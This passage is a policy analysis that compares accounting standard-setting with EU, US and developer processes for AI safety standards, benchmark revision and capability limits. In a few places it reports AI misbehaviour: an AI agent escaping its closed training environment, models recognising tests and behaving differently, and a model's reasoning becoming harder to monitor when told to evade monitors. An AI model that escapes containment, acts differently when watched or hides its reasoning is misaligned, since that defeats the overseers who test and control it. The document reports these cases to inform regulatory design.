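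At a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, December 2025). That is probably part of the explanation, but the drafts also had problems that more experts might not have solved. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found fault with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission later sent back the cybersecurity draft too, and much of it had to be rewritten.

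The committee also could not borrow as freely as the PCAOB had in 2003. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because it used a different concept of "risk" and had a different purpose. The experts therefore had to write a new standard.

Reaching consensus also takes time. By December 2025 the group working on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions on earlier comments. It had already set aside a planned catalogue of risks to finish the main text sooner.

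### The measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their work programmes, acted twice that autumn. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from starting projects that the Commission had not requested until the requested standards had been through their enquiries and the experts had dealt with the comments. The second decision, taken at a meeting on 14–16 October, went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes its two main parts:

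- A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.
- If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. The experts would deal with the comments in the next version, which they would start preparing immediately after publication.

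The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In November the committee added a calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. The Commission also agreed to assess each draft before its enquiry, to find serious legal problems sooner.

Skipping the formal vote saves the time needed for revision as well as for the vote itself. Ordinarily, the experts revise the text after the enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the revised version. Under the shortcut, companies use the version that went out for comment. The IASB did not know that the rule it published in October 2008 was faulty, whereas CEN and CENELEC could learn of a fault from the comments and still publish the text unchanged. If the Commission then cited it, companies could rely on the faulty provision until the next version came out, so the Commission's check before citation would matter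 more than usual.

The shortcut also gives national bodies a reason to vote against drafts they think are broadly sound. Suppose a national body has 40 corrections to such a draft. Under the ordinary procedure, it can vote yes and expect the experts to consider its corrections before the final vote. Under the shortcut, a yes vote helps to publish the text without the corrections, so a body that cares about them has a reason to vote no, and some good drafts could fail.

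### Objections and the reply

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that November that some experts in the committee's working groups had raised concerns about the decisions. The committee's chair worked with the project leaders on an implementation plan meant to take the concerns into account. The newsletter describes the concerns only in general terms, but the decisions gave the experts clear grounds for complaint. A few of their colleagues would finish six drafts that the working groups had spent years on, and the groups would have only a last chance to comment.

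CEN and CENELEC replied that they had a duty to balance prompt delivery against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in European standards work. Each draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to everyone. The open enquiry answers the complaint about access but not the one about influence, because comments on a draft that passed would change nothing until the next version.

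The measures may have helped some of the less wealthy participants. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the length of standards work and the cost of taking part are among the main difficulties for consumer groups, trade unions and similar organisations. On average, the Commission gives ETUC €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million a year for all their standards work, which covers more than AI. Strict time limits make it cheaper for such groups to follow a project to the end. But a small drafting group favours organisations that can spare an expert for intensive work, which large companies can do more easily.

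Outsiders cannot easily judge who has influence, because the committee does not publish its agendas, its minutes or its experts' affiliations, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended or whom they worked for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of respondents. The survey had 146 replies from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC (February 2026) warned that it might not be fully representative. The number of participants from each group is also weak evidence of who writes the text.

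The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the court ruling giving the public access to finished harmonised standards therefore did not extend to the papers behind them. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). When the IASB shortens a consultation, outsiders can at least read the comment letters and see which objections it has left unanswered.

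### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

The first standard to reach an enquiry was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It deals with an AI system's design, testing, changes, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, with an annex on consulting people about effects on their fundamental rights. Because it prescribes procedures rather than test scores, it should go out of date more slowly than an evaluation.

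| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Working group agrees unanimously on the draft |
| 30 October 2025 | Enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | Enquiry closes; the draft fails |
| 2–6 March 2026 | Experts meet to settle disputed comments |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes; the standard passes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish it |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

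CEN and CENELEC could have skipped the formal vote only if the enquiry was positive, but the draft fell short on both the number of national bodies in favour and the population they represented. It also received 1,288 comments. The experts went through them, and the revised text went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the two bodies approved the standard in June.

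Published sources give different dates for what happened next, mostly because they are dating different events. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, perhaps because it counts a formal step after the vote. The catalogue record gave a publication date of 4 August but still listed the standard as unpublished, so that date was a forecast. The British edition was already out by 23 July, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported the standard's publication on 30 July. The European Parliament's briefing says the standard was published in October, but this refers to the citation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, five days after it took effect, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*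 (2026).

The working group unanimously supported the draft two weeks before the enquiry opened. The experts' agreement was therefore a poor guide to what the national bodies would accept, which is a reason to be careful about letting an even smaller group finish the other drafts. Some national bodies may have voted no to make sure the experts dealt with their comments first. The draft may also have been unready, as the number of comments suggests.

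If the draft had passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it soon after January and left all 1,288 comments for a second version. The formal vote closed 20 weeks after the enquiry did, so following the ordinary procedure added at most about five months. The Commission then took another four months to cite the standard. The time from the opening of the enquiry to the citation was just under a year, which is quick compared with most of the accounting projects described earlier. The slow part was the 29 months between the Commission's first request and the enquiry, which the shortcut could not have reduced.

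Because the draft failed its enquiry, it could not skip the vote and go straight to publication. Had it narrowly passed, it would have been published with nearly as many comments unresolved. A better rule would have let CEN and CENELEC skip the vote only if the enquiry had raised no serious technical objection, whatever the enquiry's vote count.

### The other standards

The remaining drafts were further behind. In December 2025 the committee expected its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry on 23 January, and its draft on accuracy and robustness on 11 February, but in February both were still going through the Commission's check. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, shows that by July 2026 the committee had divided the subject again, with separate parts for logging, transparency and human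 oversight. It lists EN 18286 as the only published standard among those the Commission had requested. In October the rest were still under development.

CEN and CENELEC will therefore almost certainly miss their target of finishing the full set by the end of 2026. The measures may still have prevented a longer delay, as ETUC reported in February that work had accelerated significantly since December. But they changed how the experts finished a draft and how the national bodies approved it, and did little about the main problem the Commission had found in its 2025 review, which was that the drafts did not cover the right things in enough detail.

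### Postponing the high-risk duties

The missing standards gave lawmakers a reason to delay the dates in the Act itself. Under the original law, most duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, a few days after CEN and CENELEC published their first standard and ten weeks before the Commission cited it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties.

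| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards and other supporting tools were available, with the dates in the right-hand column as the latest possible. The final law uses those dates as fixed ones. The Commission's version would have avoided enforcing a duty before companies had the means to comply. But the companies that have to follow the duties also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so they could have delayed their own obligations by working slowly. A fixed date removes that incentive.

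A fixed date may prove too early, though, as the first expiry dates on the accounting boards' temporary relief did. By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, and companies had 14 months left before the first group of duties applied. Companies need the standards well before then because they must change their systems and, in some cases, have an outside body assess them. If most of the standards are still missing in the middle of 2027, lawmakers will probably face calls for a second postponement. The first already means that job applicants rejected by biased systems must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

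### A code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers' duties started on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for any standards on these models. Instead it has endorsed a code of practice and points developers to it. Signing the code is voluntary and can help a developer show that it complies with the Act, but it does not create the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

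The code was quicker to write, taking less than a year. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who worked from the comments of more than 1,000 participants. They published three drafts and allowed two to four weeks for comments on each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. The main reason it was faster is probably that no national bodies voted on it and the chairs could settle disagreements without consensus. The drafts were public, so in this respect the process was more open than JTC 21's.

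Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge. The Act sets no interval, so the AI Office largely decides when a revision is due. A body under no obligation to revise can easily put off revision, as the PCAOB did with its interim auditing standards. The code is likely to need revision sooner than those standards did, because its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which developers replace every few months.

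The Commission has meanwhile begun to explain the code without changing it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the code's commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The commitment distinguishes between overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The report interprets each part, sets priorities and gives a detailed checklist. It resembles the IFRS Interpretations Committee's agenda decisions, and could raise the same question of when an explanation becomes a new requirement. A developer that departs from the checklist can argue that the checklist is not in the code, but the AI Office, which enforces the duties, is part of the Commission.

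In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, including on reporting energy consumption. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), she also asked how the Commission had decided whether to adopt the code by an implementing act. The complainant said such an act would give the code general validity across the EU. A binding code would be harder for developers to ignore but also harder to revise.

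### Two American routes

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's harmonised standards and ordinarily relies on voluntary standards from accredited committees. INCITS, the main American committee for information technology standards, has a project on frontier AI risk (the risks of the most capable models). It follows the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which require a balance of interests among the voting members, an answer to every objection and a right of appeal. If the project produces an American National Standard, the public will have 30 to 60 days to comment on the draft, depending on how the committee publishes it.

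ANSI also requires a committee to revise, reaffirm or withdraw a standard within five years, and ANSI's approval lapses after ten if the committee has done none of these. The PCAOB's interim standards had no such rule. Five years is far too long for a standard on frontier models, but a committee may choose to revise its standard more often.

The White House has moved much faster. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing.

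| Route | Who decides | Who can comment, and for how long | Next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, ordinary procedure | National standards bodies, then the Commission | Anyone in a member country; 12 weeks for EN 18286 | Review within five years |
| Harmonised standard, October 2025 shortcut | The same, without a formal vote | The same | Work starts on publication |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, then the Commission | Registered participants; two to four weeks per draft | When the AI Office thinks it appropriate |
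| INCITS standard | Committee members, under ANSI's rules | Anyone; 30 to 60 days | Within five years |
| White House accord | The administration and the companies that signed | No comment period that US law requires | No date that US law requires |

The accord's commitments most closely resemble the audits of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. The PCAOB's first standard for these audits took effect more than two years after the law passed and later had to be rewritten. The accord allows a small fraction of that time, and the controls cover a technology that auditors know less well. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should test.

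A short timetable is reasonable for a first version, since the companies would otherwise continue without a common minimum, but it is riskier if no date is set for a second version. Published audit fees helped force the PCAOB's quick correction. Auditors under the accord will likewise need to publish what they tested, what it cost and what they could not check, in enough detail for people outside the six companies to see what needs correcting. Because the accord is voluntary, a later administration could also drop it without consulting anyone, as the SEC's staff did with its crypto bulletin.

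## Revision cycles for AI safety standards and evaluations

A standard that prescribes procedures, like the EU's first harmonised standard for AI, can stay useful for years. Evaluations go out of date much sooner, so a standard-setter that writes them into its rules has to revise those rules faster than any accounting board does. How much faster depends on how long a test stays useful and how much harm a hasty revision could do.

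### A test that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI keeps unpublished. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch had revised the problems by then, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision probably explains little of the rise.

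The test is now saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them. A saturated test can still establish a minimum level of capability but not a maximum. Safety work needs the maximum, because developers rely on low scores to show that their models cannot help an attacker.

The IASB's minimum comment periods for a first and second draft add up to 210 days, so consultation alone would take up about half of Tier 4's 14-month useful life. The board normally begins reviewing a finished standard within five years, and four tests like Tier 4 could saturate one after another in that time.

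ExploitBench, a test of a dangerous capability, has been revised as the mathematics test was. It measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the older flaws might have been in its models' training data, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
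| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Astra scores about a quarter higher than its predecessor on the original ExploitBench, but seven times as high on the fresh version. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the gap between the two versions does not prove that earlier models had memorised answers. Either way, a regulator who saw only the original results would have badly underestimated the change. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, an ability that neither score measures.

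Researchers have been replacing AI tests for years. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models were saturating tests such as GPQA barely a year after the tests were released, and that developers and outside researchers responded with harder ones. Standard-setters who name particular tests in a standard therefore commit themselves to supplying new ones.

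### The pace at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

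The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or at 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would trust that of a standard-setting board that publishes its comment letters.

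If OpenAI sped up by the same factor at the same time, which METR did not measure, then Tier 4 lasted three months at the old pace and eleven at double speed, equivalent to about 25 months of progress at the old pace. A new test equally far ahead of today's models would then last about a year at the current pace, or about six months if the pace doubled again.

Measurement is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues this about the abilities that matter for automating AI research. The index METR used has the same problem, because the tests behind it are saturating too.

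### How developers revise their own frameworks

Developers already revise their safety frameworks far more often than accounting boards revise standards. The dates below run to February 2026.

| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March 2025, May 2025, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 |

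The longest gap was 16 months and the shortest was six weeks. These companies can move quickly because they do not have to publish drafts or answer comments. Anthropic's policy committed the company to publishing each new version before it took effect, with a log of the changes, but set no minimum notice. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, required large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The public therefore learns of a change but has no chance to object beforehand.

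Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or substantially modified. In February 2026, for example, the company set itself a January 2027 deadline to become as good as outside hackers at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. It reported meeting the goal in October and removed it from the current list 13 days later. This record lets readers check whether a goal changed before or after the company met it.

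Critics charge that developers move their thresholds when their models reach them. The clearest support is Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision, which narrowed the range of company insiders that the next level of security had to protect against. Eight days later, Anthropic released the first model that needed that level. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it made the change when it was about to benefit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

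The research threshold shows how hard the charge is to settle. Anthropic would reach it when AI-assisted research doubled the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

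On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall progress. According to a document dated 9 November, Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. An earlier filing had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's report may not have caused the announcement.

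Anthropic did not raise the threshold to avoid declaring it met, which counts against the simplest form of the charge. But the company chose both the date and the evidence. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes the doubling that defines the threshold, so an honest company could have concluded that it was above or below the threshold.

In 2008, the IASB ended banks' use of hindsight by making each transfer take effect on the day the bank made it. Similarly, the threshold in force when a developer starts training a model could apply to that model until the developer retires it. Loosening a threshold would then affect only later models, and the developer would have to commit to a threshold before seeing the model's scores.

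### How long to consult

External standard-setters would have to consult, and a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how long the consultation should last.

Suppose that each month of delay costs c, because an outdated standard stays in force. If a body issues a new standard without consultation, its mistakes have an expected cost of K, which is the chance of a serious mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Consultation finds mistakes quickly at first and more slowly later. After t months, the expected cost of the remaining mistakes is K·e^(−t/τ), where τ is the number of months it takes to remove about 63% of it. The total cost is

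c·t + K·e^(−t/τ).

Another month is worth waiting for as long as it removes more expected error than it adds in delay. The two balance when (K/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = c, which gives a best length of

t = τ·ln(K/(cτ)),

or zero if that figure is negative. The table uses τ = 2 and compares the best length with the IASB's two comment periods, about seven months. An expiry date appears as a halving of K, because a mistake that lapses has less time to do harm.

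| Case | c | K | Best length, months | Total cost at best length | Total cost at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 1 | 20 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Fast change | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 16.9 | 35.6 |
| Slow change, expiry date | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Fast change, expiry date | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 35.3 |

When change is slow, consulting for too long does little harm. When it is fast, seven months of consultation is worse than none, which has a cost of 20 if the standard has no expiry date. But each doubling of c, the cost of delay, shortens the best consultation by only τ·ln 2, or 1.4 months. If the doubled pace that METR estimated also doubled the cost of delay, a body that ought to consult for 4.6 months should still consult for 3.2.

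More efficient consultation also lowers the total cost. If the body halves τ to 1 by keeping a panel of testers ready, the best length under fast change stays at 1.4 months, but the total cost falls from 16.9 to 11.9.

The model assumes that every month of delay does equal harm, but most of the harm may come when a developer releases a new AI model. Its smooth curve may also understate the value of the first few days of consultation. In the model, half a month of consultation removes 22% of the expected harm from errors, yet the FASB's fifteen days in 2009 exposed the worst flaw in its proposal, and the IASB's critics found the fault in its 2008 text almost at once.

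An expiry date also helps only with mistakes whose harm builds up over time. If a lax standard lets a developer release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the rule's later expiry does not undo the harm, and K is unchanged. The formula also adds together losses that fall on different people. Developers bear the burden of a rule that is too strict, while everyone else bears most of the risk from one that is too lax or late. The formula includes consultation only as a way of finding errors, but consultation also brings lobbying into the open, which is a reason to keep some of it even where the formula sets it to zero.

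### Stable principles and replaceable tests

Standard-setters can revise a standard quickly without reopening all of it by dividing it into two parts. The main text states what a developer must show, for example that its model cannot help an unskilled person break into a company's network. An annex names the current tests. The main text can then go through a full consultation every few years, while the annex can change within weeks.

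The IASB's packages of small corrections are similar in that they are not allowed to change a principle. But the 2021 cloud software decision shows that a text can change what companies do without changing the standard's wording.

An annex could change the rules in the same way. Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards before a developer releases a model that scores above 50% on ExploitBench. Astra, at 100%, would need the safeguards. If the annex replaced the test with the fresh version and kept the limit at 50%, Astra would score 39% and no longer need them, though the model had not changed. Annex writers should therefore run the same models on the old and new tests, as OpenAI did, and adjust the limit to match. A separate group should confirm that the change affects only how danger is measured, not how much danger is acceptable. The IASB already makes a similar check on agenda decisions.

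The writers must also start on the replacement early. If a new test takes five months to write, try out and consult on, work has to start by the seventh month of a test that lasts a year, or in the first month of one that lasts six months.

### What should set off a revision

A standard could require a review when models reach a set score, but a single score is an unreliable trigger. Suppose the standard required a new test once any model passed 80%. On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, which would have triggered the new test one generation before Astra. On ExploitBench, the same model scored 78.5%, just below the trigger, and the next model scored 100%. The trigger has to be low enough to allow for a large jump, and the standard needs a fixed review date in case the trigger fails.

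A trigger could also depend on the general pace of progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combines many tests into one scale and looks for an upward bend in the trend. On simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Detection will probably take longer in practice, because saturated tests hide progress and the strongest models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's pace had not changed, and that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. A standards body would therefore need scores that developers do not publish.

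Incidents could also trigger revisions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI described the pause as costly, and its competitors had no obligation to pause or to check their own environments for the same weakness. A body that had to review its standard after such an incident could spread the lesson, but only if developers had to report incidents to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators to work inside the company, report incidents and verify safety practices. This would help at Anthropic if the evaluators are allowed to report without the company's consent.

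Incidents can also distort priorities, as political pressure did when the IASB put fair value ahead of loan losses. A standards body that revises only after incidents will know most about the kinds of failure that have already happened, so it also needs to set aside time for dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

### When a rule lapses

An expiry date is useful only if something sensible takes effect when the rule expires. If a compulsory safety test lapsed, developers would have no duty to run any test. An expiry date would have caused the same problem for the PCAOB's interim standards.

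Whether an AI safety rule should expire automatically depends on its type. An exemption or a loosened threshold should expire, because protection returns when it ends. A requirement should stay in force until its replacement is ready, with a fixed date by which the standard-setter must decide whether to keep it. A standard also needs a default result for when a test saturates. If no valid test exists for a dangerous ability, the standard could require the developer to assume that its model has that ability and to apply the matching safeguards. This would give developers a reason to help write new tests, while letting the rule lapse would reward them for waiting.

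Some safety exemptions will need an extension, as the accounting boards' temporary relief did. The developer should have to request the extension publicly and explain what it has learned since receiving the exemption.

A two-week minimum consultation seems workable, judging by the rent relief and the FASB's valuation guidance. Writers of AI tests cannot publish all their questions, though, because a developer could train its model on them. They could ask the public to comment on what the test measures, how they score it and where they set the limit, while a small group of specialists checks the questions in confidence. The writers would have to name those specialists and disclose who pays them, which the European committee on AI standards does not do for its experts.

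An emergency may leave no time even for a two-week consultation. The IASB's emergency clause, which requires the trustees to approve a shorter period, is a reasonable model. But their approval is a weak safeguard when they face the same threat as the board, as they did in 2008. Overseers should therefore approve an emergency change only with conditions, including an expiry date for any loosening of requirements and a full consultation that starts as soon as the change takes effect.

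### Who would run it

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing standards for AI audits is not enough, and would lead to inconsistent standards that nobody heeds. It proposes a permanent board, modelled partly on financial accounting and aviation, that would develop auditing methods and update them as the technology changed. Auditors would examine a developer's whole process, not just the finished model. This suits a standard that separates rules about process from tests, since the rules last longer. NTIA, a US government agency, collected similar proposals in 2024 for an AI counterpart to the PCAOB.

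Under both the PCAOB's interim rules and the White House accord, nobody has to revise a hurried first version. A permanent board would solve that problem, but it would not necessarily be quick, as the PCAOB's two decades of interim standards show. A board for AI would need a published timetable for each test and an outside body that asks why deadlines were missed.

It would also need the right to see what it checks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it worked there by invitation, and Anthropic alone could decide what to remove from the report. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check halfway through, which would have covered how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. The law gives the PCAOB's inspectors access to audit firms, so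 they don't depend on the firms' goodwill.

A public board also carries political risk. If a regulator could replace its members as easily as the SEC can replace the PCAOB's, the board might lose most of them just as it was completing a revision. Fixed, staggered terms would help, as would funding from a compulsory fee, like the FASB's, that no single developer could withhold.

### Limits tied to a measure of capability

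In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of standard, which would limit the models themselves. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

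OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. The logarithm of perplexity is called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores even though this helped competitors.

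Perplexity has an advantage over most tests because it does not saturate as a list of questions does. It also covers gains that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks it is a much better basis than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days after the proposal, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. Loss describes a model only after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Much of its skill at science and programming comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for completing tasks. A limit on loss would miss that skill, be easy to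 game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

A company at the limit could, for example, keep the same base model and spend all its additional computing power on the later stage, making its models more capable without changing its official score. SPACs did something similar when they rewrote their warrants to avoid the terms the SEC's staff had named. Kaplan's objection is strong if loss is the only measure but weaker if it is one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. Anthropic has suggested other measures, including how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures are harder to compare between companies, because each company would have to count research tasks in the same way.

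Monitoring may be a hard first condition to meet. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, though Astra still struggled to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. If that trend continues, a serious limit could soon constrain developers. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. These limits have no enforcer yet, unlike the FASB's standards, which the SEC enforces.

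OpenAI's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a limit was loosened. In the accounting crises, by contrast, boards relaxed rules and left investors to find out afterwards what had changed. The proposal will work only if someone other than the developer judges the evidence.

### Where accounting is a poor guide

Most urgent changes in accounting loosened rules. An urgent change to an AI safety standard may instead need to tighten it, because someone has discovered a dangerous ability that the current tests miss. Accounting has fewer examples of urgent tightening, and they are not encouraging, since neither Auditing Standard No. 2 nor the SEC staff's crypto bulletin lasted more than about three years.

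Still, companies could afford to reverse both of those rules. The effects of an overly lax AI standard might not be reversible, so the quick route should mainly be used to tighten standards, and loosening them should require the full procedure. Developers will object that a hasty restriction on one company helps its less careful rivals. OpenAI gives that as its reason for wanting shared rules, and it is a good argument for applying urgent restrictions to all the leading developers at once.

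AI safety standards are also easier to revise quickly than accounting standards because there are few AI developers. The IASB has to give thousands of companies time to change their systems, which adds a year or more to every large project. Only six companies agreed to the White House accord's first deadlines, and their staff already run new tests whenever they train a model, so a new safety test could apply within weeks of publication.

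Publishing a test weakens it more than publishing an accounting rule does, because a developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass it. A company that has read the fair value standard still has to find out what its bonds are worth. OpenAI funded the math benchmark FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. According to Epoch, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. Epoch could check this only because it had kept some problems back, so any compulsory test should have a private portion that no developer funds or sees.

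Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026 researchers used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A bond's value, by contrast, does not depend on whether an auditor is examining it. Test writers will have to change the settings of their tests as well as the questions before the old ones become familiar.

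The most serious difference is that nobody yet measures AI risk reliably. When their automated tests saturate, developers turn to weaker evidence. An Anthropic system card discussed in a LessWrong post by wunan described all the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation and reported how much staff thought AI sped up their work. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

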